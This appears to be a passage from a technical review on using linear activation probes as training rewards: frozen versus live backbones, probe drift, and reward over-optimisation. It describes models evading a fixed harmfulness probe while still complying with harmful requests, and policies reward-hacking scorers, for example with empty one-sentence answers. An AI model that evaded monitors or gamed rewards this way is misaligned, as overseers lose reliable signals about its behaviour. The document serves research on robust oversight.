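PAIR's 0.2 milliseconds covers only the calculation on activations that the program already has. To get those activations, Kim and colleagues had to turn on the output of hidden states and attention weights during generation. Hidden states are easier to get than attention weights, because any inference engine (the software that runs a model to generate text) computes them anyway and only has to copy out the vector that the probe needs. Not every engine offers this, though.

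Attention weights are harder to obtain. Attention code such as FlashAttention is fast largely because it works through the weights in small blocks and never stores the full table, so a program that needs the weights usually has to use slower code. The tables also take up a lot of memory. For a text of 4,096 tokens, the tables from PAIR's policy, which has 28 layers with 28 attention heads each, would fill about 26 gigabytes at two bytes per number. PAIR needs only about 3,000 summary statistics per step, so the program can discard each table after summarising it, but it still has to compute every table.

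One solution is to generate text with the fast code and then read each step once more with the slower code. At 30 to 50 milliseconds per step, 20,000 steps would take 10 to 17 minutes, far more than four seconds but much less than 2.8 hours. A probe that uses only hidden states avoids the problem, but such probes made poor rewards in PAIR's experiments.

Linear probes need little storage. Xie and colleagues labelled 18,032 criteria to fit and tune the main probe in their tests on stored answers. Saving a vector of 2,048 numbers for each criterion at each of the 28 layers takes about 2 gigabytes. During reinforcement learning, the program can delete each vector as soon as the probe has scored it.

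Attention probes need far more storage than probes that read only the last token, because they read every token. RLFR's correction probe was trained on 489,260 interventions. If these averaged 180 tokens, as the policy's interventions did during training, saving one layer's activations would take about 680 gigabytes, compared with 3.8 gigabytes for only the last token of each intervention. Researchers can avoid storing the activations by rerunning the backbone each time they fit a probe, but this takes more computing time.

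### When a probe saves little or nothing

A probe saves nothing compared with a verifier or a simple check of a property visible in the text, such as length or format. Verifiers and simple checks need neither labels nor activations, and they are more reliable.

Kirin, Subhnil and colleagues found that even for correctness, a simple classifier that ignores the activations can do nearly as well as a probe. These classifiers also need labels, but they work with any inference engine and require no second model. They may be easier for a policy to exploit, since padding an answer is simpler than shifting its activations in a particular direction. A similar AUROC therefore does not guarantee an equally good reward signal.

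A cheaper judge can also remove the need for a probe if it is good enough, but Gemma itself was not good enough for RLFR. Prasad and colleagues had the untrained model write up to 256 interventions for each claim, then used either the probes or Gemma's own written grades, on a scale of 1 to 10, to choose the best. The probes' choices properly corrected or retracted 34% of the false claims that the probes had caught, compared with 22% for Gemma's choices and 17% for a single intervention chosen at random. In an earlier version of the project, they trained a policy on Gemma's written grades, and it hallucinated more than before. For this task, the realistic alternative to the probes was therefore an expensive judge with web search.

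The saving also depends on how long one set of labels stays useful. Xie and colleagues expect that a large change of subject or rubric format may require new labels. Changes in the policy's own writing may also require them. If a judge labels L new outputs for every M outputs the policy writes, the developer keeps paying L/M of what judging every output would cost. For the rubric probe, 500 new labels per pass of 6,400 answers would amount to about 8% of that cost, so the probe could be at most roughly 13 times cheaper than the judge, however fast it runs. RLFR has much less room for relabelling, because collecting its full set of labels again every 51 updates would cost as much as using Gemini for every reward.

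## What freezing fixes and what it leaves open

New labels are expensive, so most developers fit a probe only once. Researchers can freeze the probe's weights, the backbone it reads, and the labelled examples used to fit it. Designs differ in which of these are frozen, and these choices have different consequences.

### Three things to freeze

A probe with frozen weights always gives the same activations the same score. If the backbone is frozen too, the same text always gets the same score. Freezing the labelled examples saves money but guarantees neither, and the probe never learns from new kinds of text the policy starts to write later.

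Two more designs help separate these choices. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, used a probe to reward a small Qwen model for solving Countdown puzzles, which ask for an equation that reaches a target from a few given numbers. They kept the probe's weights fixed, but each round they replaced the model it read with the policy's latest checkpoint. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers from Zurich and Tübingen trained the model directly on the probe's output instead of using the probe as a reward. They call this method probe-guided fine-tuning, and they compared fixed probes with probes refitted after every update.

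| Design | Probe weights | Backbone | Labelled examples | Gradient passes through the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLFR, Xie and colleagues' rubric probe, kalomaze's scorer | Frozen | Frozen | Frozen | No |
| Countdown probe | Frozen | Copied from the policy each round | Frozen | No |
| PAIR | Frozen | Live | Frozen | No |
| Probe-guided fine-tuning, fixed probe | Frozen | Live | Frozen | Yes |
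| Probe-guided fine-tuning, refitted probe | Updated | Live | Frozen | Yes |
| Han and colleagues' network | Updated | Live | Updated | No |

Refitting the probe on the same examples is pointless when the backbone is frozen, because the activations and labels haven't changed, so the result is the same probe. If the backbone is still being trained, refitting can help, but only if researchers run the texts through the current policy again instead of reusing the stored activations.

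### Two ways to raise a probe's score

PAIR and probe-guided fine-tuning with a fixed probe freeze the same things, yet they put very different pressure on the policy. The difference is clear from the formula for the expected reward:

J(θ) = E[R_θ(y)] = Σ π_θ(y) R_θ(y)

Here θ stands for the policy's weights, π_θ(y) is the probability that the policy writes text y, and R_θ(y) is the probe's score for that text. The score also depends on θ because a live probe reads activations that the policy's weights produce. Since θ appears in both factors, the gradient (the direction in which changing the weights raises J fastest) has two terms:

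∇J = E[R_θ(y) ∇log π_θ(y)] + E[∇R_θ(y)]

The text term, on the left, makes high-scoring texts more probable. The activation term, on the right, raises the score of a text without making the policy any more or less likely to write it. For a linear probe,

∇R_θ(y) = R_θ(y) (1 − R_θ(y)) ∇(w · h_θ(y))

so the activation term moves the activations along the probe's own weights, w.

Suppose a policy writes a true answer half the time and a false one half the time, and the probe scores them 0.8 and 0.3. The expected reward is 0.55. The policy can raise it to 0.8 by always writing the true answer, which makes it more truthful. It can also reach 0.8 without becoming more truthful, if it writes both answers as often as before but its activations change so that the false answer also scores 0.8.

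Policy-gradient methods such as GRPO use only the text term. They treat a finished rollout's score as a constant and don't compute how changing the weights would change it. PAIR's training therefore doesn't directly optimize the policy to disguise its activations, even though the probe reads them.

With a frozen backbone, the activation term is zero under any training method. The score becomes R(y), a fixed function of the text, so the text term is the entire gradient. This is an advantage because the target does not change during training.

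The live design's protection also depends on how developers train and select the policy. Evolution strategies, for example, try random changes to the weights and favour those that raise the reward. They would favour a change that disguises the activations as readily as one that improves the text. A developer who saves many checkpoints and keeps the one with the highest probe score creates the same problem on a smaller scale.

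### What the activation term does on its own

At each step of probe-guided fine-tuning, the model writes some responses, and training adjusts its weights to lower the probe's harmfulness score on them. Unlike a policy gradient, this objective does not directly make harmful text less probable, but the text usually changes too because the same weights generate it. A KL penalty on ordinary instructions keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

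*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* tested fixed probes on two models that readily follow harmful requests: a Llama model stripped of its ability to refuse, and an early Mistral model that was never trained to refuse. The probes were fitted on 750 harmful and 750 harmless responses. Training loss fell to zero, which means that every token was on the harmless side of the probe's boundary by a margin. But the models continued to comply with harmful requests. Their average score on a 0-to-1 test of harmful compliance stayed above 0.40 for both models and every type of probe.

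Newly fitted probes could still detect harmfulness in these models, so the information was still present, but in a form the old probe no longer detected. When the researchers refitted the probe after each update, using the same labelled texts, harmful compliance fell substantially.

This is good evidence that a model can escape a fixed probe when training uses the activation term. The researchers did not test the same probe as a reward in reinforcement learning, so this doesn't show what would have happened in that case.

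### A rotation that changes the score but not the text

A simple construction shows that a policy's text and its activations can come apart completely. Each layer of a language model reads from a running vector, called the residual stream, and adds its result back to it. Take a rotation matrix A. Multiply every weight matrix that writes to the stream by A, and every matrix that reads from it by the inverse of A. Each activation vector h becomes Ah, but each layer undoes the rotation before using it. The model gives every possible text exactly the same probability as before. (In most current models, this also requires moving some scaling factors from the normalisation layers into the neighbouring matrices.)

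A live probe's reading changes. Suppose there are only two activations, and the probe has weights (1, 0) and a bias b of zero. A true answer produces the activations (2, 0) and a false one (−2, 0).

| Rotation | Score of the true answer | Score of the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 35° | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 90° | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 180° | 0.12 | 0.88 |

A rotation of 35° does almost no harm. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so it would compute the same advantages for these two answers as before. At 90° the probe gives both answers the same score, and at 180° it rewards the false one. A probe on a frozen copy of the original model scores the answers 0.88 and 0.12 at every rotation, because their text is the same.

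If 80% of the policy's answers were false, a rotation of 180° would raise its average reward from 0.27 to 0.73 without changing any of the answers. Training through the probe could exploit this gain. A policy gradient provides no signal toward the rotation, because the rotation leaves π_θ(y) the same for every text and so makes the text term zero.

Policy-gradient training doesn't keep the activations in place. The same weights determine both text and activations, so an update that improves the text usually shifts the activations too. The usual KL penalty doesn't prevent this because it compares only outputs. If a model's activations are rotated without changing its outputs, its KL divergence from the original is exactly zero.

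This kind of drift is less dangerous than deliberate pressure on the activations because it doesn't particularly tend to make bad answers look good. It mostly makes the probe less accurate. But if drift happens to make the probe overrate a certain kind of text, the text term will reinforce that kind of text.

### The dispute over detached probes

Engineers call a probe "detached" when they use its score as a reward in training but pass no gradient through it. Some critics think that detaching offers little protection. They argue that the policy is the network, and that its activations both affect what it writes and are affected by it. If the policy ever samples a dishonest answer that the probe misses, that answer receives a high reward and becomes more common. On this view, reinforcement learning still produces a model that lies without setting off the probe, but more slowly than training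 with gradients passed through the probe.

The critics add that a slow method isn't necessarily safe. Passing gradients through the probe might suppress a detected lie almost at once, while reinforcement learning leaves the lie in place for longer, so training has more time to find a version the probe misses. They also point out that experiments with detached probes have been short.

Defenders answer with the rotation example. The reward encourages the policy to write text that the probe scores highly, but for any given text, it does not encourage activations that the probe scores highly. They therefore expect a different kind of failure, in which the policy may learn to write text that gets past the probe, but training does not teach it to hide what it represents about that text.

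The defenders are right about the gradient, and the difference matters in practice. If the problem is only in the text, a good outside grader can find it by reading, and a frozen copy of the model will process the text the same way every time. But the critics are right that this doesn't make the reward safe, because a policy can also influence its activations through what it writes. For instance, it might precede a false claim with a confident argument that makes the probe score the claim as true. Freezing the backbone doesn't prevent this, because the frozen copy processes the same argument.

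How soon a policy finds falsehoods that the probe misses depends partly on how many samples it draws. If one rollout in 10,000 contains such a falsehood, a PAIR run of 2,000 rollouts has an 18% chance of including at least one, while RLFR's 11.8 million interventions would include about 1,200. Once reinforcement begins, a behaviour needs only about 13 doublings to go from one in 10,000 outputs to half of them.

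This calculation is simplified in two ways that have opposite effects. A falsehood spreads only if it scores above the average for its group, so it gains little where honest answers already score well. But its initial frequency doesn't limit what training can eventually find. Reinforcement learning can make a model reliably solve problems that it almost never solved before, because each small improvement makes the next one easier to sample. Training could produce an elaborate deception through similar small steps.

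A policy may learn the simplest exploits first. The LessWrong post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* studied hacks that a program can detect from the output alone. The hacks that emerged during reinforcement learning were mostly simple and obvious. The policy almost never produced the subtler hacks for which a probe would be most useful, so training had little chance to reinforce them. This supports the view that sampling limits what a policy learns, but it is only one experiment, and a longer run or a more capable policy might sample more widely.

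### How much activations drift in practice

The theory implies that a live probe can go stale, but it doesn't predict how quickly. The most relevant measurement comes from Yeung and Ramaswamy, who trained their half-billion-parameter model on Countdown for 100 updates with an ordinary verifier as the reward. A probe fitted before this training had an AUROC of 0.953 on the trained model, compared with 0.982 for a probe fitted on the trained model itself.

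The gap of 0.029 means that the old probe misordered 4.7% of pairs of correct and incorrect answers, compared with 1.8% for the new one. Using the old probe to pick the best of 16 answers also improved accuracy by 1.8 percentage points less than using the new one.

But the old probe had not become worse in absolute terms, since a probe on the untrained model had an AUROC of only 0.912 there. Training seems to have made right and wrong answers easier to tell apart, by enough to outweigh the drift. A live backbone can therefore have an advantage over a frozen one, which never gets better at recognising a correct answer. However, the trained model wrote its own answers, so the AUROCs come from different sets of answers, and the trained model's may have been easier to judge.

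No one was optimising against the probe in that test. Yeung and Ramaswamy also looked for changes in a model they had trained with the probe as its reward. They added a vector along the probe's weights to the model's activations while it worked on a puzzle, and compared its accuracy with its accuracy when they added a random vector of the same size. Before the training, accuracy with the probe vector was between 7 percentage points lower and 2 points higher than with the random vector, depending on the vectors' size. Afterwards it was 8 points higher at one size, which they interpret as a sign that training had partly turned the probe's direction into one that controls the model's behaviour.

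This evidence is weak. At the other two sizes, the differences were +4 and −5 points. Even at the size with the largest difference, adding the probe's vector raised accuracy only from 23.7% to 25.3%. Most of the difference came from the random vector, which lowered accuracy to 17.0%. In a separate test on the same model, a different direction that also predicted correctness showed no such effect.

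### Probes that survive a change of model

Larger changes to a model don't always break a probe. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) fitted linear probes to detect harmful requests in four Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. He then applied the probes unchanged to the developer's chat version of each model and to a distilled version, which DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning the original on 800,000 samples produced with its reasoning model R1.

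The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17° to 35° between the original models and their successors. Yet the probes' AUROC, which was between 0.88 and 0.93 on the original models, changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On prompts from a separate benchmark, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053. The estimates for the distilled models have wide margins of error, which allow for a loss of up to about 0.045.

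The rotation table partly explains why the probes still worked. A rotation of 35° leaves 82% of the distance between the two groups along the original direction. The probes on the distilled models kept 88% to 98% of the separation that newly fitted probes achieved. Movement at right angles to a linear probe's weights doesn't change its score, so some of the rotation probably happened in directions that don't affect the score. The size of the angle was a poor guide to how well a probe still worked, so developers should test the probe itself.

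Calibration held up less well than ranking. At the same threshold, the original probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, and 38% to 68% when applied to the distilled models. This matters for any design that relies on a threshold, as RLFR does to decide which claims to challenge.

These results are encouraging for live backbones, but Tsatsos's test was easier than reinforcement learning in two important ways. The probes were applied to prompts written by people rather than to text from a policy being trained to score well on them. Harmfulness is also a broad property, often visible in the wording, and a probe for it may survive retraining better than a probe for the correctness of a particular step.

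Tsatsos also looked at three or four models trained by reinforcement learning alone. The probes' AUROC changed by at most 0.002, but the activations had barely moved. Their average cosine similarity with the original activations was at least 0.9998, where 1 means the vectors point in exactly the same direction, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models. Tsatsos notes that an almost unchanged model can't be used to test whether a probe survives change, and he left these models out of the main study. The results show only that some reinforcement learning runs cause very little drift on ordinary prompts.

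### Probes that stop working

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found a much worse result in small models. After 1,500 steps of continued training, probes that had worked on the earlier version had fallen almost to chance. The models still contained the information. To show this, Dingeto ran the same texts through the old and new versions and fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones:

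h_old ≈ M h_new + c

Here M is a matrix and c is a constant vector. Fitting them requires no labels, only pairs of activations. When the old probe read the converted activations, it worked as well as it had originally in all nine cases. The combination is still a linear probe, because

w · (M h_new + c) + b = (Mᵀw) · h_new + (w · c + b)

so the repaired probe costs no more to run than the original.

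A pure rotation recovered only about half of what the probes had lost. Repairing them fully also required stretching or mixing 16 to 64 directions, so real drift is more complicated than the rotation example.

It's unclear why Dingeto's probes failed when Tsatsos's kept working. Model size can't be the whole explanation, because Dingeto cites work by Duan that found the same drift, and the same repair, in models with two billion and seven billion parameters. The property being probed may matter more. Dingeto's probes were for specific content, such as which word had filled a slot in a story, and a model may rearrange such details more freely than a broad distinction between safe and unsafe requests. If so, a probe for factual errors or wrong tool calls could become inaccurate sooner than one for harmful language. Neither study tested probes on a model that reinforcement learning alone had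 changed much, so neither shows how quickly a live reward probe would fail.

RLFR comes closest to a test under reinforcement learning, since its reward probes chose equally good interventions whether they read the trained policy or the frozen copy. But the policy had been trained on rewards computed from the frozen copy, so this result provides little evidence about what would happen if the probe read the live policy from the start.

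### What remains in each design

With a frozen backbone, the remaining danger is text that the probe scores too highly. Xie and colleagues' 8B probe read a frozen model, yet it eventually gave nearly perfect scores to answers that GPT-4o gave about half marks. Freezing the backbone ruled out drift as the cause, but it did not make the probe better at judging unfamiliar answers.

A live backbone has the same weakness, and its activations can also drift, so a rising reward is harder to interpret. The policy may be writing better answers, writing answers that the probe scores too highly, or producing different activations for the same answers. Developers can check for drift with little effort by setting aside a few hundred labelled texts before training and scoring them again with each new checkpoint. The texts stay the same, so any change in their scores must come from the activations. If the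 probe still ranks them correctly, drift is probably not the main problem, although it could affect the policy's newer outputs differently.

When this check finds drift, developers can refit the probe on the same texts or use a map like Dingeto's, but neither repair adds information about the policy's new outputs. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, refitted probes tracked the model's changing activations and made it much less harmful, but clear refusals made up at most 1% of its responses to harmful requests. It often produced broken text or changed the subject instead. When asked how to make a bomb, one model described a "bomb" as a very tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. The probe had learned to separate harmful from harmless responses, and nothing in its examples marked such evasions as poor answers.

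Frozen examples also tend to miss whatever exploit the policy eventually finds. If a type of misleading answer makes up one in 10,000 outputs before training, a set of 500 labelled outputs has about a 5% chance of containing one. If training raises that rate to one in ten, a fresh sample of 50 would contain about five. The policy's current outputs are therefore the best place to look for the probe's mistakes, but a probe with frozen examples is never trained on them, whichever backbone it uses.

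## How a fixed scorer fails under optimisation

Researchers ran into the problem with frozen examples years before anyone used a probe as a reward, in experiments with video games.

### Early experiments with frozen rewards

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games without access to the score. People, or a program standing in for them, compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's play. A neural network learned to predict which clip they would prefer, and its predictions became the agent's reward. The comparisons normally continued throughout training, so the network kept learning from the agent's latest play.

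In one variation, Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the beginning, when the agent could barely play. The resulting agents did poorly. In Pong, for example, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless volleys that repeated the same moves. Clips of early play cover only a small part of the game, so the reward network had learned only part of what earns points.

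Freezing a reward model can fail even after the model has seen good play. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) let reward models learn alongside agents in nine games, with 6,800 comparisons spread over training. They then froze the model from the most successful run of each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than the agents whose reward model had kept learning. Their predicted reward rose dramatically while their true score collapsed. Freezing did no such damage in the other six games, but it did not significantly help in any of the nine.

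Most of the labels in this study came from a program that read the true game score, so careless labelling probably did not cause the failure. The new agents had found loopholes in the reward model. When comparisons continue during training, annotators can rank an exploit lower as soon as it becomes common. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the reward model.

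These experiments are old, and their setup differs from language model training. The reward models were small networks that read screen images, whereas a language policy starts out fluent and usually trains with a KL penalty. But the experiments still suggest a risk in fitting a probe to the outputs of a good policy, since another policy may produce outputs that the good one never did.

### The scaling laws of 2022

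The Atari results show that a frozen reward can fail, but not how much optimisation it takes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of humans and treated its score as the true reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model, trained smaller reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on those labels, and optimised a policy against each one.

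They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. The true reward, relative to the start, followed a different curve for each method:

best-of-n sampling: R = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R = d (α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce the gain. Both depend on the reward model and on the method, so the values for one curve don't apply to the other.

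For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence depends only on n, the number of answers to choose from:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. The true reward then peaks at d = α / (2β) = 2.5, where the KL divergence is 6.25 and n is about 1,400.

| d | KL divergence | n | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 25 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 |
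| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0.80 |
| 5 | 25 | 200 billion | 0 |

Most of the gain comes early, and sampling alone can hardly do serious damage, because cancelling the whole benefit would take 200 billion answers. Papadatos and Freedman chose from at most 32 answers in their sycophancy test, which corresponds to a d of only about 1.6. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of updates, so doubling the length of a run roughly doubles d.

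The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). If α is 1, lowering β from 0.25 to 0.2 moves the peak from about 20 to about 55, so a modest improvement in the reward model can postpone over-optimisation considerably. The decline is also gentler than for best-of-n, with the gain disappearing at 2.7 times the peak distance instead of twice. One reason is that reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence to achieve the same improvement. When Gao and colleagues plotted the true reward against the proxy reward instead of d, the two methods looked much more alike.

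Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less certain. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right near that point.

Larger reward models had a lower β. Training on more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did barely better than chance. The true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a six-billion-parameter policy and one a fifth of that size, the only two sizes tested. The proxy reward kept rising roughly in proportion to d, so it gave no sign that the true reward had peaked.

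The formula also gives a rough estimate of the true reward lost by freezing the reward model. If developers retrain the model k times at equal intervals of d, and α and β stay the same, the true reward increases by β d log k. With α at 1 and β at 0.25, four rounds would add about 40% to the gain at d = 2 but more than double it at d = 20. This suggests that freezing loses little reward in a short run but a lot in a long one, though Gao and colleagues derived the result without testing it and expect it to break down when the rounds become very short.

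Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in quality mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout that data, but at some length this stops being true. Random errors alone would not make quality peak and then fall. If a score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing high scores partly selects for high noise, so quality rises more slowly than the score but still rises.

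### Later work on the curve and on labels

The evidence supports the general shape of the curve better than the exact formula. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's preferences as the true reward. The reinforcement learning formula fitted their results with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in d, like the one for best-of-n, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula.

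Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, the true reward can't rise by more than

√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

standard deviations. K is the KL divergence, M is the number of labelled comparisons, and p is the chance that a labelled answer is relevant to a given prompt. Once K is larger than the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this limit. With p = 1, 500 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.7 standard deviations and 500,000 allow 5.3. A thousand times as many labels therefore raises the ceiling by only 41%.

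Aouad and colleagues tested the rule by having a 70-billion-parameter reward model label up to 300,000 comparisons. They trained much smaller reward models on these comparisons, then used the smaller models to choose among up to 8,192 answers. The highest true reward grew with the square root of log M, as predicted. With noise-free labels, this relationship explained 97% to 99% of the variation, although log M fitted about as well for the smallest reward model.

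They did not train any policies by reinforcement learning. Their theory also assumes that a label reveals nothing about other answers, whereas a probe is meant to generalise from its labels. Still, the result is a reason to expect that adding more labels of the same kind will help only slowly.

All of these measurements come from language models fine-tuned on preferences. It is unclear whether the same curve applies to a linear probe and, if so, which values of α and β would suit it. None of the probe experiments described so far reports true performance and KL divergence at enough points to fit the curve.

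### A probe that rewards correctness and style

A small example shows how a linear probe could produce such a curve. Suppose that a probe responds to two features of an answer, its correctness c and its style s, both measured from the starting policy's average:

probe score = 2c + s

Style gets some weight because the well-presented answers in the stored examples were more often correct. In truth, style matters only when it is extreme, and then it makes the answer worse:

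true reward = c − 0.05 s²

Style is also easier to change. The starting policy's answers have a standard deviation of 1 in correctness and 2 in style, so an answer with 2 extra units of style is about as common as one with 1 extra unit of correctness. The style penalty averages only 0.2 on such answers, and a probe can leave it out without losing much accuracy.

If the two features are independent and normally distributed, the most efficient way to raise the probe's score is to shift each feature in proportion to its weight times its variance. That is 2 × 1 for correctness and 1 × 4 for style, so style moves twice as far despite having half the weight. At distance d, correctness has risen by d and style by 2d:

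probe score = 2d + 2d = 4d

true reward = d − 0.05 × (2d)² = d (1 − 0.2d)

The table above shows this curve. The probe score is 10 at the curve's peak and 20 at d = 5, where excessive style has cancelled the entire benefit of better answers. The decline would be even steeper in practice, because once an answer is fully correct, only style can raise the score. A policy trained on Countdown puzzles against a linear probe collapsed after exploiting a stylistic cue.

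Small changes to the probe's weights make a large difference to the true reward. If the weight on style were 0.5 instead of 1, the true reward would peak at d = 7.9 instead of 2.5, and the peak would be four times as high. With no weight on style, the true reward in this example would never fall. Removing a confound from the labelled examples can therefore help far more under optimisation than one would predict from its effect on stored answers.

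### Is a simpler scorer safer?

Prasad and colleagues argued for simple probes on the grounds that they have fewer ways to fit the labels wrongly. The example partly supports this, because a probe with two weights can only go wrong by weighting a feature badly, and a researcher can look for that mistake.

One objection to linear probes is that they can't represent exceptions. A probe's score is a weighted sum of features, so it can't learn that style helps only up to a point, which requires a curve, or that a confident tone is good only when the claim is true, which requires the effect of one feature to depend on another. The score keeps rising as the policy moves further in the direction of the probe's weights. Turning the sum into a probability caps the score at 1 but doesn't change the order of the answers, so GRPO still favours the most extreme ones.

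A linear probe can penalise overdone style if the backbone already computes something like it as a feature, because the probe is linear in the backbone's activations and not in the text. But fitting will give that feature a negative weight only if the labelled examples include overdone answers. Those answers are rare before training, so a frozen probe will often fail to penalise them even when the backbone computes the feature.

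The survey by Wang and colleagues traces reward hacking to compression. An evaluator that reduces a complicated goal to a simple score will give the same score to very different behaviours, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, and training favours whichever is easier to produce. A linear probe is an extreme case. If it reads 4,096 activations, they can change in 4,095 independent directions without affecting the score. A large reward model also outputs a single number, so it also fails to distinguish some behaviours, but the sets of behaviours it scores the same have more complicated shapes.

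Experiments have not settled whether simpler reward models are less robust. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models were more robust, which seems to count against simple ones. But their small reward models were small throughout, so they also had poorer features. They did not test a simple classifier with rich features, such as a probe on a 12-billion-parameter backbone. The same caveat applies to Rafailov and colleagues' finding that smaller models rely more on simple features such as length.

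Xie and colleagues compared backbones of different sizes and found that the largest gave the most accurate linear probe but the worst policy. They ran each size only once, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that better features are not enough to make a linear probe robust. A cleaner experiment would fit a linear probe and a larger network to the same activations and labels, then optimise a policy against each.

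For now, the argument from simplicity is most convincing when labels are scarce and the policy stays close to the examples the probe was trained on, but it gives little reason to trust the probe over a long training run.

### Process reward models that rewarded empty answers

More recent experiments show that other fixed scorers can fail quickly. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) studied process reward models, which are language models fine-tuned to score each step of a solution. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, using a fixed process reward model as the only source of reward.

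With a Skywork model as the scorer, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. With a Qwen model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with one sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step.

That sentence earned full marks because the Qwen model is trained to find the first wrong step, and a solution's reward was the score of its worst step. A solution without any mathematics has no wrong step to find. Any step reward that only penalises mistakes, including one from a probe, could have this weakness. Xie and colleagues' rubrics offer some protection, since an empty answer fails most criteria.

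The Qwen model had looked safer in tests on prepared text. When Tiwari and colleagues inserted a false assumption into a solution, the Qwen model's score fell by 0.78 on average, compared with 0.15 for a Skywork model of the same size. They also searched for strings of up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The search raised the smaller Skywork model's average score from 0.24 to 0.95 but failed against the Qwen model. However, the search could only add text, which can't hide a bad step when the worst step determines the score, whereas a model trained with reinforcement learning could omit the steps altogether.

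The policy trained on the Skywork model wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. To measure the effect of style, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased its solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average reward from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472. By this measure, style accounted for 43% of the gain. Correct answers can't explain much of the remaining 57%, because the policy still solved almost none of its training problems.

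This was an unusually hard test because the policy hardly ever found a correct answer. The scorer had almost no correct answers to reward, so exploits were nearly the only way for the policy to increase its reward.

### A frozen critic that lasted 300 updates

A fixed scorer did much better in *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026). PPO trains an extra network, the critic, to predict the reward. Developers normally discard the critic after training, but the paper's method, Reward-Free Policy Optimization (RFPO), freezes it and uses its predictions as the only reward for further training.

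Li and colleagues first trained a policy and a critic, each with four billion parameters, on maths problems, using a verifier to mark about 563,000 rollouts. They then took the policy from update 700 and the critic from update 800, so the critic had learned from a slightly more advanced version of the policy it would reward.

The critic scored longer answers lower, even among answers to the same problem that were all correct or all incorrect. Li and colleagues estimated this bias from 512 rollouts and subtracted it from the score. Answers above a threshold then earned a reward of 1, and all others earned 0. The rule agreed with the verifier on 93.4% of those 512 rollouts.

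Li and colleagues trained three policies this way for 310 to 378 updates, with 1,024 rollouts per update and no KL penalty, and none of them collapsed. After 300 updates, the policy they tested most fully averaged 41.1% on four sets of problems, compared with 41.8% for a policy trained with the verifier and 40.0% for the policy that both started from. They conclude that RFPO matches the verifier, but the absence of a collapse is the more informative result, because 300 updates with perfect labels added only 1.8 points.

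The critic also continued to rank answers well, with no significant decline in its AUROC on the policy's latest rollouts over 310 updates. However, the reward slowly became inflated. The share of rollouts that earned a reward was 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the share that was correct at the start, and about 5 points higher by update 300. The share of correct rollouts rose by only one or two points, so between two thirds and four fifths of the increase in reward was spurious. A longer run might have over-optimised the critic, and a stable AUROC would have given little warning.

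The same critic failed when Li and colleagues used its continuous score as the reward, without the threshold. They tried this in four more runs, which differed in how strongly they corrected for length. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2026, a set of 30 problems on which the starting policy scored 21.2%.

| Strength of length correction | Change in answer length | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
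|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −35% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| 16% | −4% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| 34% | +13% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| 56% | +34% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

Length played the same role here as style in the two-feature example. The policy shortened its answers when there was no correction, but the strongest correction made it lengthen them until nearly all hit the limit of 5,120 tokens. The policy trained with the strongest correction peaked at 29.2%, above the verifier-trained policy's best result of 25.0%, then fell well below its starting point. The highest of many noisy test results is biased upward, but after Li and colleagues adjusted for this, the peak was still higher than those of the runs with a threshold (25.7% against at most 22.7%).

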